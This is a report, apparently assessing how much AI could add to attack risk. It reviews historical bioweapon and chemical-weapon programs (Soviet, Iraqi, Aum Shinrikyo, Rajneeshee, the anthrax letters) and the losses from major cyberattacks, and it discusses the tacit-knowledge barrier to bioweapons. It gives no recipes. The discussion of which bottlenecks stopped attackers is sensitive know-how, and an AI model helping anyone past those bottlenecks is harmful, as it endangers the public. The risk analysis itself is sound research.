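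The program's best-known deaths were accidental. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a filter. Of 77 people reported infected, 66 died, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the cause was an accident at a biological weapons facility. The death toll was about seven times the nine deaths that Tin and colleagues found in half a century of biological terrorism. Smithson also attributes a 1971 smallpox outbreak in Kazakhstan to an outdoor Soviet test. Estimates of expected deaths from a state program should therefore include accidents, even if the state never intends to use its weapons.

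Iraq provides the clearest evidence that biology itself was part of the difficulty. Saddam Hussein's government killed thousands of people with chemical weapons, but it put its biological agents into bombs and warheads designed for chemicals, and the impact would probably have killed the agents or spread them badly. UN inspectors thought Iraq was years from solving this problem. Living organisms can die or change at every stage, and experience with one does not transfer easily to another.

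Organization was another difficulty. Weapons scientists need to learn from each other, and much of what a team knows is tacit or divided among its members, so no single expert could rebuild the weapon from documents. Secrecy hinders this learning. Soviet managers told new scientists not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories. By the mid-1980s, Iraq's program hired more for loyalty to the ruling party than for technical skill. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found the same limits in South Africa's program and in Aum Shinrikyo's.

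Money and organization were not enough to produce a good biological weapon, and chemical weapons needed much less of both. A lone actor has even fewer colleagues than a secret program, which is a reason to doubt that an individual could succeed where Iraq failed. It is also a reason to take AI help seriously, because a system that can troubleshoot experiments could partly replace the missing colleagues. Secretive governments could also benefit from this help, even though they are already better equipped than individuals.

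### Why governments held back, and whether others would

As many as 23 states may have had a biological weapons program over the past century, but few of them used the weapons. Germany was the first to do so, when its agents infected animals that the Allies were buying during the First World War. Carus finds that the known uses since 1945 were essentially no more advanced than Germany's sabotage.

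One reason for restraint is that an army cannot easily control a disease. The army may infect its own soldiers, as Japan's did, and the effects take days to appear. In 1969 the CIA thought Soviet commanders were skeptical of biological weapons for these reasons. It was wrong about their plans, since Soviet doctrine for a total war included biological attacks on American and other NATO targets, with smallpox and plague as the strategic weapons. Fear of losing control may prevent limited use of these weapons, but it may not prevent their use in a war that both sides expect to be ruinous.

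Governments also fear retaliation, and some have nuclear weapons, which threaten an enemy more reliably than chemical or biological weapons do. Britain ended its offensive program in the mid-1950s because of tight budgets and its reliance on nuclear deterrence. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and expanded its program anyway. In 1991 Saddam planned to answer any unconventional attack on Iraq with biological weapons, which suggests he was holding them in reserve. But Iraq also planned to follow a conventional air raid on Riyadh with a flight that would spray a biological agent over the city, and it called off the second flight only because the first was shot down.

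International law has been the weakest restraint on building these weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war, but it had no means of checking compliance, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate. The Soviet Union was among the first to join the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons altogether, and a year later it set up Biopreparat, the civilian cover for its weapons work. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and then attacked its own people with chlorine. Still, the treaties may have prevented programs that we do not know about because they never started.

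It is hard to say how much each restraint mattered. The Soviet Union never fought the total war it had planned for, and Iraq's weapons probably would not have worked. Neither case shows that fear or law would have stopped a government with effective weapons and a reason to use them.

The threat of retaliation does little to deter a lone actor, who has no territory to bomb and may expect to die. It does more to deter an insurgent army that could lose towns and supporters, although the Islamic State held territory and still used chemical weapons. Secrecy makes every kind of attacker harder to deter, including states, because a disease with a delayed onset can look natural and leave nobody to punish.

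How much an attacker fears losing control of a weapon depends on the attacker's goals. A separatist group that spread a contagious disease would endanger the people it claims to represent, but a cult that hoped for the end of the world might not care how far the disease spread.

The Geneva Protocol covers only governments, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make it a crime for anyone to acquire or use such weapons. Governments can enforce these laws only in territory they control. EUISS notes that when the Islamic State used chemicals against Kurdish fighters in northern Syria, the Syrian government had a treaty duty to act against the attackers but did not control the territory.

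## Case studies of groups and individuals who attempted mass poisoning or infection

Aum Shinrikyo came closer to running a government-style weapons program than any other group without its own territory. It had laboratories, a chemical plant, university-trained staff and tens of millions of dollars. Its two sarin attacks killed about 20 people, and its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. In 2002 a snack seller near Nanjing killed about 40 people with rat poison because a rival's shop was doing better. Case studies help explain such differences because they record what the attackers knew, whom they could reach and what went wrong.

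### Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons

The fullest account of Aum's biological work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The Japanese authorities had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently nobody had questioned these members in detail about the biological ones. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, and for some details the team had only one member's memory to go on.

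Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, took the name Shoko Asahara and later preached that only cult members would survive a coming apocalypse. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, wrote in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, put worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and reported one leader's estimate that the cult was worth about $1.5 billion. The money came from donations, expensive courses, computer sales, restaurants and extortion. Only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, with the cult's wealth behind them. Ordinary members worked in the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making.

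The cult's violence escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara ordered members to burn the body in secret. The next year they killed one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave the cult, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars campaigning for parliament and won almost no votes. After that, Asahara told the inner circle to obtain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. By then its members had committed enough crimes together that none could easily leave.

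Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology. He had little practice with bacteria, but Aum's chosen weapons depended on growing them. The cult made enormous volumes of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin. Mice exposed to it stayed healthy, and so did a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. Aum released it anyway in 1990, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody is thought to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice.

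In 1992 the cult Aum Shinrikyo turned to anthrax, but it seems to have obtained only a vaccine strain, which is too weak to make people ill. In the summer of 1993 members released it from the cult's building in Kameido, in eastern Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records 41 complaints about the smell on June 30 and 118 the next day. Health officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. The officials checked the surroundings and found no obvious danger. Police also took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the Tokyo subway almost two years later.

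Bleek argues that the program had more than enough problems to make it fail. Aum apparently never possessed a dangerous strain of either organism. If it had, its members would probably have struggled to grow it and would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and their crude equipment would have infected few other people, if any. In the Swiss cheese comparison, each of these problems was a separate slice, so advice that solved one would have left the others in place.

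Poor management made all of this harder to fix. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). They also quickly lost interest in technical problems and moved on to new schemes, including uranium prospecting in Australia and machines to cause earthquakes. The group continued even after the mice survived, when a competent team would have stopped.

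### The sarin attacks

Aum did make a working nerve agent, despite having the same leader and the same bad habits. Danzig's explanation was that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a suitably trained chemist can follow a known recipe. Aum could also buy the equipment and materials on the open market. Its engineers designed a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, although Olson calls the design crude by industry standards. An accident in the summer of 1994 put the plant out of service, and the cult tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers to help restart it. Its own scientists could make sarin, but most were too young and inexperienced to keep a factory running.

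On June 27, 1994, Aum members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, beside a building where three judges lived. The judges were about to rule on a property dispute that the cult's lawyers expected to lose. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight people and injured about 660, according to Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020) in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. The police spent months suspecting a local resident whose wife was among the victims, and Aum remained free to attack again.

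The Tokyo attack followed on March 20, 1995, when five members released sarin on five subway trains converging on the government district. Aum had learned that the police were about to raid it, and Olson writes that it wanted to kill as many police officers as possible. Sources put the dead at 12 or 13. Olson counts just under 3,800 injured, while 6,226 people filed injury reports with the police. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, lists 54 people with severe injuries, 980 with moderate ones, and more than 5,000 others who sought medical help.

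Many of the 5,000 were lightly affected, but some survivors still reported symptoms years later. Sugiyama and colleagues analyzed questionnaires that 747 survivors filled in between 2000 and 2009. Between 60 and 80 percent reported symptoms such as tired eyes and blurred vision, and the share did not fall over the ten years. About 35 percent had signs of post-traumatic stress. The true shares are probably lower, because the sample covers only 12 percent of survivors and those who still felt ill had more reason to attend the annual checkups. Even so, the harm went far beyond the 13 deaths.

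Aum would have killed more people with the assault rifles it had bought from the former Soviet Union than it did with sarin. Bleek begins with the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, whose manifesto recommended anthrax, though there is no evidence that he ever had any. Breivik killed 77 people with a bomb and guns in one afternoon in 2011, more than three times the combined toll of Aum's two sarin attacks.

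Aum kept its weapons programs secret mainly because the Japanese police did not look hard. Danzig called their pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax". When they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in the autumn of 1990, the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Ordinary policing therefore delayed Aum considerably, even though the police had no idea that the weapons existed. But the prospect of a raid also set off the Tokyo attack.

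Asahara eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like Aum into wasting their time. Bleek finds this unlikely but agrees that bioterrorism is harder than people often suppose. Bleek also warns against taking too much comfort from Aum's failures, because the cult kept returning to biological weapons after each one. A better-run group with Aum's money and persistence might have worked out what was wrong.

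### Groups with narrower aims

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had a limited political aim. They had built a commune in Wasco County, Oregon, and hoped to win control of the county government in the November 1984 election by making other voters too ill to vote. That autumn, in a trial run, they contaminated salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, and made 751 people ill. A nurse ran the commune's medical clinic, which had its own laboratory, so the plotters had some training and a lawful reason to keep bacteria. They did not repeat the attack on election day, after county officials had blocked a separate plan to register large numbers of newcomers as voters.

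Health officials at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers. About a year later, they learned that the Rajneeshees were responsible, when the commune fell apart and, as Tucker records, members turned informant. The Rajneeshees were no better organized than Aum and had far less money. They succeeded because they chose a hardy, familiar germ and an aim they could achieve with it.

The Islamic State had more of a government's resources than any other group in these cases. After it captured Mosul in 2014, it held a large city with a university and its laboratories, and it employed specialists who had worked on weapons for Saddam Hussein. It used chlorine first and then poor-quality mustard agent that it made itself. One of its worst attacks, on the Iraqi town of Taza in March 2016, injured hundreds of people and killed at least one child, a tiny fraction of the deaths at Halabja. American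 forces killed or captured several of the specialists, and the loss of Mosul in 2017 ended most of the work. The group carried out roughly twice as many chemical attacks as Aum, by the National Academies' count, but killed far fewer people with them. It killed many thousands of people over the same years with guns, bombs and executions.

The motive in Hawaii was commercial. Michael Miske, who ran the criminal organization behind the nightclub attacks, owned the termite company and had also been in the nightclub business. Prosecutors said members released the fumigant in rival clubs to drive away their customers. In 2024 a jury convicted Miske of racketeering, murder, and other crimes, and he died in custody before sentencing. Nobody in the organization had to learn chemistry, because a licensed business already supplied the product and people who knew how to handle it. The group used the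 chemical several times without intending to kill, so the case is a poor guide to what it could have done if it had wanted to.

### The anthrax letters and Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax powder to American news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After seven years, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland for decades. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so the case never went to trial.

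The FBI's evidence was circumstantial. Genetic tests linked the powder to a flask that Ivins kept. He had also spent unusually long nights alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings and could not explain them well. Investigators proposed that Ivins feared for the future of the vaccine program and wanted to revive support for it.

There are serious doubts about the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the powder came from. More than a hundred other people had access to material from the flask in Ivins's laboratory that the FBI identified as the source, although the FBI said it had ruled them out. No witness or document placed Ivins at the New Jersey mailbox where the letters were posted.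 Some of his colleagues did not believe that anyone could have made the powder in the laboratory unnoticed. The FBI had earlier wrongly pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who won a $5.8 million settlement from the government.

These doubts are more about who sent the letters, and whether that person acted alone, than about what sort of person it was. The powder came from a laboratory research strain, so the sender probably had laboratory access whether or not it was Ivins. If the FBI was right, one person with an Army laboratory's training and equipment did in a few weeks what Aum had failed to do in years.

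The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters may not have wanted many deaths. Some of the letters said they contained anthrax or advised readers to take penicillin, and these warnings could have prompted early treatment. The one person who clearly had the necessary skill may therefore have lacked the intent to kill on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo had that intent but not the skill. A catastrophe would require both, and no known non-state case involving a living organism has combined them.

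### Poisoners and plotters with little training

Chen Zhengping, a snack seller near Nanjing, put rat poison in a competitor's food in September 2002. The poison killed some of the victims and made about 300 others ill, and the authorities executed Chen a month later. He needed no money and almost no skill to prepare the attack. In Wakayama, Japan, in July 1998, someone put arsenic in a pot of curry at a neighborhood summer festival, killing four people and making 63 others ill. The courts convicted Masumi Hayashi, a local resident whose husband had worked in termite extermination, and sentenced her to death. She has always said she is innocent. The evidence was circumstantial and the courts never established a motive, so the case is weak evidence about lone poisoners' motives.

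*Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a review of chemical attacks since antiquity, includes the 1982 Tylenol murders, in which seven Americans died after taking painkillers laced with cyanide. The poisoner is still unknown, nobody has been tried, and it is only an assumption that one person did it. The review also lists the deaths of more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American cult, from cyanide in Guyana in 1978. It calls them a mass suicide, although about 300 of the dead were children. The Peoples Temple deaths resulted from the leaders' control over their followers, and they outnumber the 546 known deaths in START's main database.

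Most of the deaths in these cases occurred because the poisoners had access to people who trusted what they ate or drank, and an AI system would have added little to that access. A poisoner can kill only those who consume the poison, so the attack at Nanjing killed dozens and could not have killed many thousands.

In 2018, Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne, made a small quantity of ricin at home and planned to use it in a bomb. He supported the Islamic State and had no scientific training. German police arrested him that June, after a foreign intelligence service noticed his online purchases. Courts later sentenced him to ten years in prison and his wife, Yasmin H., to eight. The couple formed a small cell, and jihadists online encouraged and advised him, although accounts often describe him as a lone attacker.

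Sief Allah H. failed because somebody noticed what he was doing, but he did obtain the toxin, which is evidence that a novice can achieve something. It is less clear that he could have hurt many people with it, since no known ricin attack has killed large numbers.

Most of the real plots among the seven cases that Tucker compared also ended because they were discovered. Two college students in Chicago, who called their group R.I.S.E., planned in 1972 to kill most of humanity and begin again with a chosen few. They fled to Cuba when others discovered their bacterial cultures. FBI informants infiltrated the Minnesota Patriots Council, an anti-government group that had made ricin in 1991. Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist who had obtained plague bacteria, had been arrested by 1998. A lone actor with fewer confidants has fewer people who could reveal the plan, but Harris gave himself away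 by talking openly about biological terrorism.

| Case | People and money | Skill and access | Time | Aim | Known harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | About a dozen leaders, a wealthy cult | A virologist working with bacteria | 1990–1995, with breaks | Mass killing | None | Members' confessions after 1995 |
| Aum, sarin | As above | Young chemists and engineers | Mainly 1993–1995 | Killing judges, then police | About 20 dead, several thousand hurt | Investigation after the Tokyo attack |
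| Rajneeshees | A few leaders, a commune | A nurse and a clinic laboratory | Months in 1984 | Winning an election | 751 ill | Informants, a year later |
| Islamic State | A small army with a city | Former Iraqi weapons staff | 2014–2017 | Battlefield use and terror | Few dead, hundreds hurt | Open use in war |
| Hawaii nightclubs | A criminal organization | A termite company | 2015–2017 | Hurting rival businesses | Number hurt unknown | Wider criminal investigation |
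| Anthrax letters | Probably one person | Probably a laboratory insider | Two mailings, three weeks apart | Disputed | 5 dead, 17 ill | The letters themselves |
| Nanjing | One person, almost no money | Access to a rival's food | One attack | Ruining a rival | About 40 dead, 300 ill | Arrest soon afterward |
| Wakayama | One person, by the courts' account | Access to a shared meal | One attack | Unknown | 4 dead, 63 ill | Arrest within months |
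| Cologne | A married couple, little money | Online advice | Months | Mass killing | None | Intelligence tip |

### Whether tacit knowledge decides the outcome

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the greatest barrier to making a biological weapon, for both terrorist groups and state programs, is a lack of access to people with the right specialized knowledge. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), a review of the book, welcomed it as an answer to exaggerated claims that governments and terrorists can easily make such weapons.

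Aum pursued both chemical and biological weapons, which gives a rare chance to separate the effect of organization from that of the weapon. Both programs were badly managed, with flattering subordinates and a need for secrecy, but only the biological one failed completely. Poor organization therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It seems to hinder work much more when that work depends on hard-won experience, as it does with living organisms. The anthrax letters fit this account, since the probable sender already had that experience.

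Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account fits the poisonings much less well, although she never meant it to cover them. The Rajneeshees are harder for it to explain, because they made 751 people ill with a living organism and only clinic-level training. One answer is that the case shows nothing about deadlier weapons, because salmonella is easy to work with and rarely kills healthy adults. If so, the barrier depends heavily on which organism the attacker chooses.

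SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, attacked the argument on this point in October 2026. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from handling basic laboratory tools to a veteran scientist's judgment. They arrange these abilities by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a procedure reliably and recognizing common mistakes take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years.

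Some analysts accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse does not require it, so a defense that relies on inexperience is weak. They point out that basic skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, about 7,500 students a year compete in an international contest to engineer organisms, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate some error.

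These figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but they are weaker evidence about people who must learn alone and in secret, because most of the students had teachers, equipment and permission. The degree count also affects a different part of the formula for added risk, because it implies a larger pool of people who already have the basic skills. Although those people would gain less than complete beginners from AI help with the basics, their numbers could make trained but unremarkable scientists a greater worry than novices.

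Aum's failure is compatible with both positions. Endo had laboratory training well beyond the basics. Two leading members said that the anthrax team knew it had only a vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal, which Bleek thinks was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities. The cult then produced the material in bulk without evidence that the plan had worked. It seems to have lacked the judgment that SecureBio places at the difficult end of its scale. The disagreement is over whether there is a route to mass casualties that doesn't require such judgment. No historical case demonstrates such a route, and SecureBio could hardly publish the details that outsiders would need to check whether one exists.

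If AI can partly replace missing colleagues, it might supply some of that judgment. In a George Mason University podcast (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new tools, including AI, do not overcome the barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. That was a reasonable view of the systems available in January 2024, which were much weaker than today's. All of these cases happened before anyone had such a system, so they cannot settle whether AI would help. Controlled trials with novices test this more directly.

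### Famous cases and missing ones

Nearly all the detailed evidence on non-state biological weapons comes from a handful of notorious groups. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, writes that Aum remains the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers. It was one of the strangest groups to attempt such an attack, and Bleek cautions against generalizing from it. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the older literature, notes that skeptics point to how little Aum achieved for its money, while others point to the fact that it succeeded with sarin at all.

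*Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) traces how writers copied false claims about the program from one another. Olson and Tucker, also writing in 1999, both listed Q fever and Ebola among the agents that interested the cult, and Olson added cholera. Bleek, who could draw on the interviews, says the cult seriously pursued only two agents. The longer list makes the program seem much more capable than it was.

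The Tokyo attack and other events of the period led several prominent officials and scholars to predict a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) compared such fears with what had happened after roughly 25 years. The predicted attack had not occurred, although its absence does not show how close any unknown group came.

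Attacks that nobody recognized are missing from the record. People mistook the Kameido release for a bad smell and attributed the Oregon outbreak to poor kitchen hygiene. Both were identified as attacks only because the groups collapsed and their members talked. Olson suggests that some of Aum's biological releases may have hurt people whose doctors blamed another cause. A lone actor's release of something harmless would probably leave no record, because there would be no patients and no fellow members to confess.

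## Damage from cyberattacks, by type of attacker

A computer program that copies itself, unlike a poisoned meal, can reach millions of strangers without extra work by its author. Individuals with ordinary skills may therefore have caused billions of dollars in losses. How many have is uncertain, because estimates of the losses from a single attack can differ a hundredfold. Nobody has reported that AI played a part in any of the attacks below.

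### Worms and viruses written by individuals

A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely over the internet. It reinfected machines much faster than Morris had expected, and many of them stopped working. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the worm had clogged the network, so they arrived too late.

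GAO's *Internet Computer Virus*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Morris worm destroyed no files and mainly took up staff time. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers, apparently by assuming that every site had the same share of infected machines as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the loss at $100,000 to $10 million. Experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files, so the loss was small partly because Morris did not try to do damage.

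In March 1999 David Smith released Melissa, a virus that spread by email, from a home computer in New Jersey. The Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002) records that Smith acknowledged more than $80 million in damage as part of a plea agreement. Commercial estimates run from $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion. The plea figure is a minimum that both sides accepted, so the total may be higher, but it is the only figure that anyone had to defend to a court.

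The ILOVEYOU worm began spreading on May 4, 2000. Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines, had earlier proposed a thesis on a program that would steal passwords so that people could get online without paying. His college rejected it for advocating illegal behavior, according to Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Love Bug worm*. Twenty years after the worm's release, de Guzman admitted that he had released it to steal passwords. "I didn't expect it would get to the US and Europe," he said in a BBC interview quoted in Slashdot's *20 Years Later, Creator of World's First Major Computer Virus Located*. He was never prosecuted, because the Philippines had no suitable law at the time.

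Two weeks after the Love Bug outbreak, a GAO official told a Senate subcommittee that early damage estimates ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion and that GAO had no basis for judging between them. The testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), also reports that the Department of Labor spent about 2,800 hours on cleanup, the Veterans Health Administration about 240 and the Department of Justice about 100. At an illustrative $50 an hour, Labor's cleanup would have cost about $140,000, and it would take about 70,000 cleanups of that size to reach $10 billion. Lost working time would add to this, since some agencies went without email for days. But Pew Research Center's *The Love Bug* (2000) found that the worm had hit a "surprisingly small number" of American internet users.

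Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, wrote the Sasser worm in 2004, according to news reports cited in *2001-2013* (2015), a survey of major cyberattacks. Losses are usually estimated at $500 million, but the origin of that figure is unclear.

### The Mirai botnet

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one person or group controls. In 2016 three young Americans, one of them a Rutgers University student, built a botnet called Mirai from several hundred thousand poorly protected cameras, routers and similar devices. They used it to flood websites with traffic, partly to gain an advantage in the business of hosting Minecraft servers. They count as a small cell in this report.

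One of the three then published the code. That October, other people used a version of it to attack Sony's PlayStation network. They also overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. One of the attackers, who was a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty. Sony put its lost revenue at about $2.7 million, and there is no reliable estimate of total losses. A court separately ordered the Rutgers student, Paras Jha, to pay $8.6 million for attacks on the university. These are the best-supported figures for Mirai, and they are much smaller than one might expect given how many people noticed the outage.

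### Criminal organizations

Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In many ransomware gangs, a core group writes the software and collects the payments, while partners break into companies for a share of the money. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, finds that the ransom is typically less than 5 percent of the total cost and often less than 1 percent. Most of the cost comes from lost production and repairs.

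In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a $4.4 million ransom. The survey compares the ransom with more than $25 million a day in lost revenue. That figure looks too high for the company alone, since its revenue the year before was about $1.3 billion, or less than $4 million a day. It might include losses to fuel sellers, but nobody can check it without a breakdown.

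In February 2024 another gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, and hospitals and pharmacies went unpaid for weeks. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of about $22 million. That April the company expected the attack to cost it up to $1.6 billion, but by the end of the year it put the cost at about $3.1 billion. These figures come from a listed company's accounts, so they are much more reliable than most damage estimates, but they leave out hospitals' losses.

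In the spring of 2025, attackers disrupted the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, put the combined cost at £270 million to £440 million. Police later arrested four people aged 17 to 20. At the end of August, an attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production at its factories for more than a month. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, which it describes as a loosely affiliated collective. Such a group is hard to classify because it has members but may lack the leadership of an ordinary criminal organization.

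According to Wells (2025), the Centre estimates that the Jaguar attack cost £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and the attack disrupted more than 5,000 organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the estimate includes lost production, rebuilding computer systems and losses in the supply chain. The figure covers the whole British economy, but TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* mistakenly reports it as the company's own loss.

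Insurance records miss most of these costs. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports Cyberwrite's comparison of 26 major incidents with a study of nearly 70,000 insurance claims. Half of the claims from large enterprises exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5 percent exceeded $22 million. The most expensive incident cost about $3.1 billion, 140 times that upper figure. Cyberwrite sells risk models to insurers and recommends larger policies, so it benefits from the conclusion.

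### States

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. Analysts usually measure the damage by how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program, and their estimates range from a negligible delay to about two years.

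The US and British governments attributed WannaCry, a ransomware worm released in May 2017, to North Korea. The worm spread to 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated the global cost at $4 billion, according to Cyber Security Hub's *Global Cyber Attack*. The ransoms brought in only about $140,000.

NotPetya followed a month later. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, aimed it at Ukraine, but it also crippled multinational companies that did business there. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data by paying. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Journalist Andy Greenberg collected figures totaling about $2.3 billion from six large victims, including $870 million at the drug company Merck. More than three-quarters of the White House estimate is therefore extrapolated to other victims.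 An estimate from RAND, a US research institute, ranged from $3 billion to $57 billion.

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. This is the most reliable of the large loss figures, because anyone can check the transfer on a public ledger and the market price that day. The figure is the value stolen, which may be more than the thieves were able to keep.

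The table uses dollars and pounds of the time and adds three worms whose authors are unknown.

| Attack | Date | Attributed attacker | Estimated loss | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1988 | Graduate student | $100,000–$10 million | A researcher's estimate |
| Melissa | 1999 | One man | Over $80 million, or $1.1–1.5 billion | Plea agreement, or commercial estimates |
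| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Student | $100 million–$15 billion | Early press figures and commercial estimates |
| Klez | 2001–2002 | Unknown | $0.75–19.8 billion | Consultancies and websites |
| SoBig | 2003 | Unknown | $1.1–37.1 billion | Consultancies and websites |
| MyDoom | 2004 | Unknown | $4–38.5 billion | A consultancy and websites |
| Sasser | 2004 | Teenager | $500 million | Repeated figure of unclear origin |
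| Stuxnet | Found 2010 | US and Israel, unacknowledged | No accepted figure | Physical damage and delay |
| Mirai attack on Dyn | 2016 | Small cell using published code | No reliable total | Partial company figures |
| WannaCry | 2017 | North Korea | $4 billion | Risk-modeling firm |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Russia's GRU | $10 billion (range $3–57 billion) | White House estimate, with RAND's range |
| Colonial Pipeline | 2021 | DarkSide gang | $4.4 million ransom, total disputed | Company statement |
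| Change Healthcare | 2024 | Ransomware gang | $3.1 billion | Owner's accounts |
| M&S and Co-op | 2025 | Young suspects, arrested | £270–440 million | Monitoring centre's model |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 2025 | Loose collective, by press reports | £1.9 billion (range £1.6–2.1 billion) | Monitoring centre's model |
| Bybit | 2025 | North Korea | $1.5 billion | Market value of stolen currency |

### A catalogue of the largest losses

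Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, lists 24 cyber events since 1998 in *Rewriting History* (2026). Each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The entries add up to about $356 billion, but the article's summary by category totals about $378 billion. His earlier version, *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, listed 21 events totaling $310.4 billion in 2023 dollars.

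For comparison, the article puts the cost of natural disasters in 2024 at $320 billion. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, a slide deck by Johansmeyer (2026), gives $635.8 billion for the same year. The lower figure is roughly equal to the cost of all the catalogued cyber events combined, and the higher one is considerably more.

The catalogue draws on 93 published estimates from 20 sources, from which Johansmeyer chose one value per event. Many of the estimates come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which often repeat each other. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer settled on $1 billion and called the process "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". The lowest NotPetya estimate left after outliers were removed, $8 billion, was Johansmeyer's own offhand remark at a conference. Johansmeyer discloses all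 of this and published the underlying estimates so that others could choose different values.

The article doesn't sort the events by type of attacker. The next table does so using public attributions, in 2025 dollars.

| Attacker | Events | Total loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified individuals | 4: Chernobyl, Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Sasser | $38.5 billion | 11% |
| Criminal groups | 5: Zeus, CryptoLocker, MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK | $9.8 billion | 3% |
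| States | 2: WannaCry, NotPetya | $18.2 billion | 5% |
| Hackers in the India–Pakistan conflict | 1: Yaha | $21.7 billion | 6% |
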